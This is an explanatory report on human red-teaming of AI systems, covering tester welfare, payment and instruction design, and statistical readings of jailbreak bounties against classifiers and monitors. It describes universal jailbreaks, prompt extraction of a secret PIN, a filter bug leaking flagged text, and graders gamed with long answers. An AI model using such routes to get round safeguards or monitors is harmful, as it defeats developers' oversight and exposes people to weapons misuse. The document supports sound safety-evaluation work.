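Some red-teamers work with material about child abuse, suicide or racist violence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people in 2023 who moderated online content, labelled data for AI systems or red-teamed them. The nine red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, while most of the whole group spent 30 to 40. But red-teamers also have to think up the abuse and type it in. One participant read white-supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then shared it with the team. The researchers found that people who were better at making a model produce harmful answers could feel worse about themselves for having done it.

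Across the whole group, people with more weekly hours of exposure tended to sleep worse (the correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. The survey included only nine red-teamers, too few to show how common these problems are among them. People who sleep badly for other reasons may also find the work harder.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that playing the abuser is stressful in itself, apart from the stress of seeing unpleasant things. They cite an experiment in which people gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual woman. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. But the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 experiment mostly felt positive about their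 task, so the effect varies with the person and the assignment.

The strain may also make the results less reliable. One person told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content could impair their judgement. A red-teamer who has read 200 violent replies may rate the next one as mild, and the developer will then treat it as a low priority. Pendse and colleagues suggest that stress could also make people less inventive, but leave this for future research. If they are right, a company that neglects its red-teamers will also think its product is safer than it is.

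Most of the evidence on protection comes from content moderators, who remove harmful posts from online platforms. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but no less general distress. Those who worried more about confidentiality had worse results on every measure. Because the moderators were surveyed only once, the study can't show whether the services helped or whether healthier people were more willing to use them.

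*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which offered them training in coping with stress during paid hours. Their average score for secondary trauma, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in their first three months and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout got slightly worse. Only 131 people answered the last survey, and their average had started at 20.2, so it rose by about a point, which could be chance. The researchers work for TaskUs, and they had no comparison group without the training, so the study can't show that the programme prevented anything.

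Savio and colleagues also review attempts to make the material less distressing. Several studies found that blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing their work. In another study, showing cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks was associated with higher stress among experienced moderators. Blurring does little to help red-teamers who have to write cruel messages and read the replies.

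Pendse and colleagues borrow ideas for red-teamers from other professions. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind after a performance, and a red-teamer could similarly use a separate computer profile for the work and close it at the end of the day. Managers could vary the topics each person handles, pay experienced colleagues to offer support, and tell red-teamers which safety features their reports led to. These measures are sensible and cheap, but nobody has yet shown that they work for red-teamers.

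Some protections also weaken the testing. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list of prompts was a relief, because "I didn't come up with this." But working through a list is a fixed test that software can run. *PersonaTeaming* suggests a possible compromise. Practitioners felt more distance from the material when they wrote about an invented user in the third person than when they wrote as that user, and they still had to come up with the content themselves.

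Offering therapy is not enough either. All nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five used it. Gillespie and colleagues warn organisers not to conclude that an event was safe just because nobody visited the on-call therapists. People may stay away because they fear for their jobs or think a confidentiality agreement forbids them to talk.

Welfare and coverage conflict most sharply for the people whom hateful content targets, who often recognise it best but may also be hurt most by reading it repeatedly. A participant in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted "everybody there" when testing a feature, but cautioned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. A team can reduce the load by letting people choose their topics and by asking them to judge a sample of answers instead of producing hundreds.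 Automation could reduce it further, though Pendse and colleagues expect software to take over the familiar attacks first, leaving people with fewer but more disturbing cases.

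## How do pay and instructions change what red-teamers find?

A developer has to decide what to pay red-teamers for and what to tell them to look for. Both choices affect the results, and published reports often leave them out.

### What each kind of payment encourages

If a company pays $50 for every dangerous answer that someone gets past its biology filter, a tester who finds one weak point can keep rewording the same question and collect $50 each time. The company may end up paying for 40 reports of one weakness. A bounty for a universal jailbreak, like Anthropic's, limits this because rewordings of one question don't qualify.

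An hourly wage removes the temptation. It also suits hard problems, on which a good tester may find nothing for weeks. But a tester who sends dull questions all day earns just as much, and if neither finds anything, the company may not be able to tell them apart.

A single large prize encourages ambition, but it also gives entrants good reason to hide their discoveries until the deadline, because a rival could improve on them. The developer then learns of a serious weakness weeks later than it could have, and other entrants waste time finding it again.

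Organisers often combine these methods. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues used to compare people with software, the seven top scorers won between $250 and $8,000. The organisers also paid $200 per challenge for the shortest successful attack. A rival could take that prize by finding a shorter one, so people had a reason to keep working on challenges that someone had already broken. However, the length of an attack has little to do with how dangerous it is.

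Bounties for AI safety are a fairly recent idea. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that outsiders had little incentive to look for safety problems in AI systems and no formal way to report them. It recommended that developers try bounties. It also warned that red teams that work together might all adopt the same methods and become falsely confident.

In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024), the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter proposed paying red-teamers more for answers that are more harmful and more different from earlier finds. Each kind of failure would earn less as more people reported it, so red-teamers should spread out without anyone assigning them topics. The economists also wanted other people to judge the answers, since red-teamers often assess their own success, and an independent organiser to run the exercise, because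 a developer that chooses both the incentives and which findings to report can choose them to make its model look safe.

### Two experiments with a novelty bonus

The same economists then tested whether paying for novelty works. Their 2025 draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, still contained notes about missing tables and references. Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), gives the finished version.

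The researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and another 554 in July through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person had three chats with an AI model and tried to make it produce harassing replies. OpenAI's moderation software scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. Other software scored each reply's novelty by measuring how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier reply from anyone in the same group. The comparison excluded replies from the current chat, so people could develop an idea without lowering their own score.

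Everyone received a fixed sum plus a bonus for the best reply in each chat. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two bonus rules. For the harm-only group, the bonus depended on the harassment score. For the novelty group, it depended on the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score, and participants saw both scores after every reply. The novelty scale ran from 0 to 1 in April and from 1 to 2 in July.

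Suppose the standard bonus is £1 and someone obtains a reply with a harm score of 0.8 and middling novelty:

| Bonus rule | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm only (April and July)** | £1 × 0.8 | £0.80 |
| **Harm × novelty, April** | £1 × 0.8 × 0.5 | £0.40 |
| **Harm × novelty, July** | £1 × 0.8 × 1.5 | £1.20 |

In April, the novelty group could never earn more than the harm-only group for the same reply, so lower pay might explain a poor result. Under the new scale in July, the novelty group always earned at least as much. If it did worse both times, low pay could hardly be the reason.

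Before the experiments, the researchers registered a prediction that the novelty bonus would raise novelty-weighted harm. This is the harm score multiplied by the novelty score on the 0-to-1 scale, so it is high only for replies that are both harassing and unlike earlier ones. It fell in both experiments:

| Average score | April, harm only | April, novelty | July, harm only | July, novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
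| **Harm** | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| **Novelty** | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| **Novelty-weighted harm** | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

People with the novelty bonus obtained replies that were clearly less harassing and hardly more novel. For novelty-weighted harm, the one-sided p-values were 0.025 in April and 0.037 in July. A one-sided p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in this direction, if the bonus made no difference. These p-values slightly overstate the evidence, because the researchers had predicted a gap in the opposite direction. A two-sided test, which allows for a gap in either direction, gives 0.050 and 0.074, so the July result would be weak on its own. The drop in harm is more certain, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

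Lower effort may explain part of the April result, since the novelty group sent 8.5 messages per chat that month, compared with 9.3 in the harm-only group. But in July the novelty group still did worse, even though the two groups sent almost the same number. Both groups used much the same approaches, but most of these approaches produced less harassment when people were also trying to be original.

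Walter attributes this mainly to divided attention. The novelty score was also a poor guide, because it showed that a reply resembled earlier ones but not where to look instead. Some participants may also have found something that worked, seen a low novelty score and switched to a topic where they had no success. The experiments didn't measure attention directly, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

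### Paying for novelty only when the harm is real

The novelty group got more barely harassing replies than the harm-only group. Among replies with a harm score of at least 0.5, the novelty group's were slightly more novel (0.42 against 0.41 in April and 0.42 against 0.40 in July). The novelty-weighted harm of these replies was also higher in April (0.33 against 0.31), but in July it was higher only at the strictest cut-off, a harm score of 0.75.

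Excluding weak replies makes the bonus look better, but it also weakens the comparison. The bonus affected which replies passed the cut-off, so the remaining groups no longer differ only by chance and the bonus rule. An average also doesn't show how many replies are left. If one group has 100 serious failures and another has 60 that are slightly more varied, a developer would probably prefer the 100.

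Walter recommends setting a minimum level of harm before introducing a novelty bonus. For the biology filter, an expert might first confirm that an answer is dangerous. The company would then pay $500 if the weakness was new and $50 if it was a variation on a known one. Neither experiment tested such a rule, since the researchers excluded the weak replies only afterwards. Walter also suggests that people first explore widely and then concentrate on the promising areas.

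The draft by Rehse and colleagues also compares how much novelty-weighted harm each group produced for the same total in bonuses. The novelty rule was cheaper than the harm-only rule in April and more expensive in July, largely because of the payment formulas. The reply in the example above has a novelty-weighted harm of 0.4 whichever group obtains it, but it costs 80p under the harm-only rule, 40p under April's novelty rule and £1.20 under July's. The comparison also leaves out the fixed payments, which the organiser must make even to people who find nothing.

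In both groups, the half of participants with the higher bonuses produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harm. Walter concludes that choosing skilled people matters more than designing clever incentives. Some gap was inevitable, because the participants were split by bonus and the bonuses depended on harm. But the novelty bonus didn't help the higher-earning half either, so it didn't fail only because it distracted people who couldn't do the task.

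It is uncertain how far these results apply to professional red-teaming. Participants attacked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model from 2023 that the researchers chose because its safeguards were loose enough for amateurs to get results. They typically spent a little over half an hour on the study. A specialist who works on one filter for a month has time to learn what others have found and then look elsewhere, and might respond to a novelty bonus much as the economists had hoped. But the experiments show that an organiser shouldn't assume this without a trial run.

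### A bounty that is worth more on hard tasks

Sometimes a developer already knows what kind of failure to look for and wants to measure how much harder a new safeguard makes that failure to produce. This requires people who keep trying even when the task looks hopeless. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI designed a bounty for this purpose.

The researchers had trained a model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow instructions from OpenAI or an app's developer over conflicting instructions from a user. In one task, the attacker tries to extract a PIN that the model must not reveal. A program checks each reply, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked.

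OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD, and asked each to attack ten different combinations of a system and a type of task. The three systems were the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each reply, and an attack failed if the monitor caught the violation.

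Workers received base pay, and OpenAI added $30 to a pot for every worker assigned to a combination. Most combinations had 17 workers, which made the pot $510. Those who succeeded split it equally, so each got $30 if all 17 succeeded, $170 if three did, and $510 if only one did.

This rule makes difficult tasks worth attempting. Suppose each of the 17 workers succeeds independently, at the average rates OpenAI later observed. A typical worker could then expect to win about $30 on the original model and about $21 on the monitored system, because the few who succeed on the monitored system get much larger shares. With a flat payment of $83 per success, the worker could still expect about $30 on the original model but only $6 on the monitored system, so many people would sensibly give up on it.

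The shared pot also discourages workers from helping each other. A lone winner who explains the attack to one colleague may receive $255 instead of $510. Guo and colleagues wanted this secrecy, because a single clever attack passed around the group would make everyone look more capable than they were. Secrecy would be a drawback in an exercise meant to find as many weaknesses as possible, since people couldn't build on each other's work. The rule doesn't reward variety either, because all the winners can use the same attack.

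These were the results:

| | Original model | Retrained model | Retrained model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks attempted** | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| **Success per task** | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| **Average attempts per task** | 32.84 | 52.39 | 43.08 |

The protected systems faced more attempts than the original and still failed less often, so reduced effort doesn't explain the red-teamers' lower success rates. The effort figures are worth publishing because the same success rates would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked if attempts had fallen from 33 to 5 per task. Retraining made a large difference, reducing successes from about 98 to 31. The monitor's additional effect is less certain, because the drop from 31 to 19 could be chance.

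The test doesn't show that the bounty caused the extra effort, because every worker had the same payment rule and there was no comparison group. If people stop once they succeed, they would also tend to make more attempts on a harder system under any payment rule. Still, people who try more than 40 times on tasks they mostly fail are making a real effort.

The table covers only 804 results, but 127 workers attacking ten combinations each would have produced 1,270. If workers skipped the combinations that looked hardest, the success rates are too high, possibly by different amounts for the three systems.

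### How the wording of instructions affects results

Red-teamers also need to know what counts as a find. The CSET researcher who won a prize at DEF CON did so only after asking an organiser what the contest meant by a "flaw". Most reports give few such details, and until recently nobody had systematically studied how much they matter.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used people and 190 software. They identified thirteen ways in which the instructions differ. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the subject, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine describe the surrounding exercise:

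- the expertise required
- the system under attack and how testers reach it
- what testers may and may not do
- their role in the process
- how someone scores the results
- the format of reports
- limits on time or attempts
- whether people work at the same time
- the incentives

Red-teaming exercises vary widely in instructions and length. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers in 2022 to "make the AI behave badly", while other exercises gave people a list of forbidden categories with a definition of each. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Two companies can therefore report tests of the same system for the same kind of harm after giving their red-teamers instructions that had almost nothing in common.

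To measure the effect of wording, the researchers took five sets of real instructions written for human red-teamers, including Anthropic's from 2022. An AI model rewrote each set nine times, to ask for each of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the general category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific one named a particular poison. This gave 45 sets of instructions.

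The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each set, and the researchers sent them to five target models, making 22,500 simulated attacks. Another model graded the answers, of which 20,812 were usable. The share of successful attacks varied with the instructions:

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| **Detail about the harm** | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
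| **Length** | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| **Examples** | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| **Definitions of harm** | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

The average success rates at each level of detail combine opposite patterns. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The researchers suggest that naming a severe physical danger makes a well-guarded model refuse, while broad instructions leave the attacker free to find something less protected. An organiser who wants to know about a specific danger still has to name it, even if the success rate falls.

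Examples had the largest effect in the table, perhaps because they give the attacker a pattern to copy. But the success rate doesn't measure variety, so it may be high even when every attack imitates the same two examples and the test explores very little.

The evidence about examples, definitions and length is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. The researchers controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but only recorded the other properties afterwards. Rewriting the five original texts didn't change whether they had examples, so the comparison is between a few organisations' texts, which differ in many other ways. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker and as the target. This makes it less likely that the patterns are a quirk of one model, but they still come from only five original texts.

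All the attackers were AI agents, so any conclusion about human red-teamers is an inference, though a plausible one, because psychologists have long known that people answer the same question differently when the wording changes. But people can ask an organiser what an instruction means, or skip the long ones. They also lack an AI model's safety training, which may affect the results. The attacking model refused to write attacks when the researchers switched on its step-by-step reasoning. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions of harm may lower success by triggering refusals, whereas a person who reads a definition might understand the task better. The researchers present their simulations as a reason to run such studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

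Among the AI attackers, at least, changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. A company that tests one model for psychological harm and its successor for physical harm could mistake the effect of changing the kind of harm for an improvement in safety.

### What an exercise has to disclose

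A change in payment can mislead in the same way. Suppose red-teamers report 10 failures in one version of the biology filter and 40 in the next. The new filter may be worse, or the company may have switched from an hourly wage to $50 per find, and 30 of the reports may be rewordings of one attack. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company publishes how it paid people and how it counted repeats.

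Few organisers provide this. The review by Feffer and colleagues records an incentive for only 14 of the 38 human exercises, and in 12 of those it was money. Researchers who study how people make decisions with help from AI report payment more often. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) examined 97 papers in that field, and 88 described at least part of the payment scheme, such as the base pay, the bonus or the conditions for earning it.

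Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions participants were given. Organisers sometimes have good reason to keep the exact text private, since detailed instructions for attacking a model could help someone misuse it. In that case, the researchers suggest describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions. Readers also need to know the number of attempts, as in OpenAI's test, and whether participants could share their work.

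A short paragraph can include all of this. For the biology filter, it might state that 20 biologists each worked 15 hours for $60 an hour, plus $500 for each new weakness that two outside experts confirmed. Variations on a known weakness earned no bonus. The instructions asked for dangerous laboratory advice in general, gave two examples and named no organism. The biologists made 6,000 attempts in total and could not see each other's work. A reader would then know that a low count partly reflects the rule against paying for repeats, that the two examples may have narrowed the search, and that several people may have spent hours on the same weakness without knowing it.

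## How much does it prove if red-teamers fail to break a safeguard?

A failed attack on a safeguard is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the red-teamers may have been too few, too inexperienced or too poorly paid. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an unusually well-documented case. These filters check users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that an AI model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic tested successive versions in a bounty programme, a public demonstration and a further series of bounties.

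### A bounty that nobody fully won

Sharma and colleagues describe the first programme, which tested a prototype safeguard for the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, chosen mostly by how another AI model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. The researchers counted 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and ran into the filter at least three times.

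Every red-teamer received the same ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as one strategy that got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the strategy got the model to answer, and $95,000 in total.

The researchers put the same questions to a model without safeguards to decide what counted as an answer. One AI model turned the unguarded model's replies into a checklist of expected details for each question, and another graded the participants' answers against it. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers. For example, if those answers averaged 10 points out of 12, a participant needed at least 5.

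Participants sent in 113 reports. The researchers excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or about the wrong subject. None of the other 85 answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. Nine answered more than six by that standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

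One report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak. It worked because of an error in how Anthropic had installed the filter, which let users see up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count this report because the filter had recognised the harmful text. That is a fair way to judge the filter, but an attacker would still have received the text. So although nobody found a universal jailbreak for the filter itself, it is doubtful that the same can be said of the full system they were attacking.

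### How many hours did people spend?

Anthropic had no record of working hours, only logs showing when each person sent messages. Sharma and colleagues therefore estimated each person's hours by dividing the programme into equal blocks of time, counting the blocks in which the person sent at least one message, and multiplying by the block length. Someone who writes at 10:05, 10:20 and 11:40 is counted as working for an hour with half-hour blocks, but for half an hour with ten-minute blocks.

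To choose the block length, the researchers paid participants $50 to report how many hours they had worked, and told them the payment did not depend on the answer. They then picked the length that best reproduced the total hours reported by the 69 people who replied. Using that length for everyone gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant.

The estimate depends heavily on which 69 people happened to reply. The researchers measured this with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation many thousands of times on random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. To check whether the resulting range was wide enough, they repeatedly chose the block length using 45 of the respondents and predicted the total hours of the other 24. They had to use the 99.9% range from a plain bootstrap to be right 90% of the time. The final 90% interval ran from 3,242 to 7,417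 hours, and the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary comes from its lower end.

Resampling cannot correct for people overstating their hours, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Automated attacks could also distort the total, but excluding messages sent too fast for a person to type changed it by less than 150 hours.

### What the bounty could not rule out

Participants earned nothing extra for answers with more than half the unguarded model's detail, so most had little reason to go further. The finding that nobody got more than six fully detailed answers may therefore reflect how participants were paid as much as how well the filter worked. The result at half detail is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

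The checklist also caused trouble because it gave points for expected terms and details, which participants found they could collect by writing very long answers. When Sharma and colleagues read high-scoring answers, they found that many lacked the context someone would need to act on them. They conclude that participants were mostly exploiting the grading rather than getting past the filter, which would mean that the scores overstate the harm. But participants who could earn money from weak answers had less reason to look for dangerous ones, so a better checklist might have led them to stronger attacks.

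The exercise was easier than real life in one important way. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try again. A would-be poisoner with no training in chemistry gets no such feedback and may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The participants' failure is therefore stronger evidence for the safeguard than it would have been without the feedback.

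The prototype was also far too strict to release, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a much less restrictive version, which the participants never attacked. The researchers tested it on a random tenth of the messages participants had written to attack the prototype. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these messages, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the filter. Ordinary safety training reduced the rate to 14%, the prototype filter to 0.5%, and the new filter to less than that.

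Sharma and colleagues say the results may not be fully representative because the test was a fixed set of messages that exploited gaps in the prototype. So the usable version had not faced the thousands of hours of attacks that the unusable version survived.

### Five days without a break

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The demonstration had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader immediately showed whether an answer was detailed enough. Two days in, the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

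Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another's attack was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. The other two got answers to every question, but not with one strategy that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

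The company reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart of results also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count apparently leaves out anyone who tried that level and didn't pass it.

The grader made mistakes here too. It was a version of Claude, and it refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most people just ran it again. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result with a corrected grader, and it regraded two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. With only four winners, even a few such errors could have changed the outcome.

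Anthropic reasonably points out that instant grading made the demonstration easier to break than a real product, and that it left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could investigate people who kept triggering the filter and fix weaknesses. Still, a developer who had stopped the test after five days would have reported that hundreds of people had failed to break the filter.

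The break is consistent with the earlier bounty's result. When none of a group of independent attackers succeeds, statisticians often use the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the true success rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the size of the group. For the 183 active participants in the bounty, that is 1.6%. So among 10,000 people with similar skills who worked equally long, as many as 160 might have found a universal jailbreak. In the demonstration, 1 entrant in about 339 did, or 0.3%. This is only a rough comparison because the two systems and sets of questions differed, but the break should not have been a surprise, since the bounty result had not ruled out a success rate of 0.3%.

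### One find in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues report the next series of bounties, which tested four successive designs. The first used separate filters for prompts and answers. The second checked each answer together with its prompt. The third had two stages, with a filter that used little compute deciding which conversations needed one that used more. The fourth, the production version, replaced the first-stage filter with a check on the model's internal activity.

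Participants had eight questions, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered at least six of them at half detail. They measured each system by the number of such finds per thousand attempts. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the range of true rates that fit the data:

| System | High-risk finds | Attempts | Finds per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
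|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older, separate filters** | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| **Prompt and answer together** | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| **Two-stage** | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| **Production version** | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The production version had the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four. But a rate based on one find is very uncertain. If the true rate averaged 5.57 finds per 198,000 attempts, there would still be a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. If it averaged 0.025, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. Dividing both averages by 198 gives the table's interval in finds per thousand attempts, and its upper end is about 220 times its lower end.

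The interval contains the older system's rate of 0.0187 finds per thousand attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 finds on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Participants would have needed to make about 298,000 attempts, still with only one find, for the interval to exclude the older rate.

There is stronger evidence that the new designs are better as a group. Together, the three had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate. If all four systems were equally hard to break, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4.5% of the time.

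Changes to the programme complicate even that comparison. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top payment to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with their checklists. It also added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail, which partly fixed the earlier payment problem. These changes should have produced more and better attacks. But Anthropic also cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions. Someone whose attack worked on six of the eight questions would have had less reason to report it, and each unreported attack would have made the system look safer.

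### Why an attempt is not a lottery ticket

The intervals in the table understate the true uncertainty because they treat every attempt as an independent draw, and real attempts aren't independent.

Cunningham and colleagues counted every message from any user who had more than 5% of their messages refused. The count includes follow-up questions and small changes of wording. The 2,000th variation on a hopeless approach will probably fail too. But a successful attack may build on hundreds of failures, so a person's chances improve with time. People who found high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system reported spending an average of 33 hours on each.

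Suppose the 198,000 messages amounted to 500 distinct approaches, and one worked. The 95% interval for the success rate of a new approach is then about 0.005% to 1.1%. An attacker with 200 new ideas would have between a 1% and an 89% chance of breaking the system. That range is too wide to be much use to a developer, even though 198,000 attempts sounds like a lot of evidence.

One person can also make several of the finds. If one gifted participant had made eight of the 13 finds in the older system, the comparison would mainly show whether that person took part again. The published counts don't show how many people made the finds, and a table of finds per person would be more informative than the number of messages.

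The best evidence that the choice of attackers matters is that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, while no bounty participant found one in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report the experts' success in a footnote and say it took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty measured only what its own participants could do, and the developer of a weapons filter also has to worry about more skilled attackers.

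The result also depends on how success is defined. In Anthropic's programme, an attack that got answers to seven of the eight questions would be a high-risk vulnerability but not a universal jailbreak. The research organisation FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so this attack would qualify.

### Measuring how long a break takes

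If skilled people can eventually break nearly everything, a developer may learn more by measuring how long it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared how long its experts needed to find one for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later one took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack.

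Unlike a count of zero breaks, the time taken to break a safeguard distinguishes a weak safeguard from a strong one, even when both fail. It also allows comparisons within a product. According to the summary of a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, and those against other harmful content took ten minutes. A developer who publishes only the first figure makes its safeguards look stronger overall than they are.

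But each time comes from a few experts on one occasion, and the forty-fold increase is calculated from two such measurements. A different team might take two hours or twenty. The figure can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes the attack, because everyone else can then repeat in ten minutes what first took seven hours.

Cunningham and colleagues also report times, and treat the production version's 30 hours as a good sign because it was the longest minimum among the four systems. That comparison is weak because the older system's minimum is the fastest of 13 finds, while the production version had only one find. Even if the two were equally hard to break, the fastest of 13 finds would usually be quicker than a single find.

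FAR.AI measures the cost of breaking a safeguard instead of the time it takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes software that combined known kinds of attack into several hundred thousand prompts and sent them to four models. An attacker using this software would spend an estimated $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, meaning an attack that works in every domain tested. The software found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

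That is a useful way to report a failed attack because it states how much effort the safeguard withstood. FAR.AI says such a result is "not a certificate of safety". The software used only known building blocks, and FAR.AI deliberately held some back. For some models, adding human expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### Turning test results into a safety argument

A developer still has to decide whether seven hours, or $14,000, is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how it might make that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The paper's example is about novices who want to cause large-scale harm and need weeks or months of help from an AI system.

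Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how the number of answered requests grows with the time each red-teamer spends on evading safeguards. Finally, an "uplift model" adds that time to the work a novice would have to do anyway, and estimates how many would give up. In simplified form, the yearly risk is:

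expected harm = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

The safeguard works by lowering the average chance of success. Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and one in ten of those who stay until the work is finished succeeds. With invented figures for how many would stay:

| Situation | Time needed | People who stay | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
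| **No AI system** | 60 weeks | 1 | 0.1 |
| **AI without safeguards** | 10 weeks | 40 | 4 |
| **AI with safeguards** | 30 weeks | 5 | 0.5 |

The unguarded system adds 3.9 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.4. The developer may release the guarded system if its limit is 0.5 successes a year. If someone publishes an attack that saves the extra 20 weeks, the guarded system's figure starts to rise back towards 3.9.

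For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue after release, with red-teamers searching the internet and black markets for attacks. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need time to finish their work. A developer that can repair or restrict the system within one month would therefore act in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this argument fails for harms that need only a few requests.

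Under this approach, a developer has to believe three things before relying on a red-team result. The requests must be representative of what an attacker needs. The red-teamers must be more capable on average than the people they stand in for, with comparable resources and good reason to succeed. The safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in the product. Anthropic's first bounty probably met the condition about skill, at least for novices. Its choice of questions is a weaker point. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different set of ten could have given a very different result.

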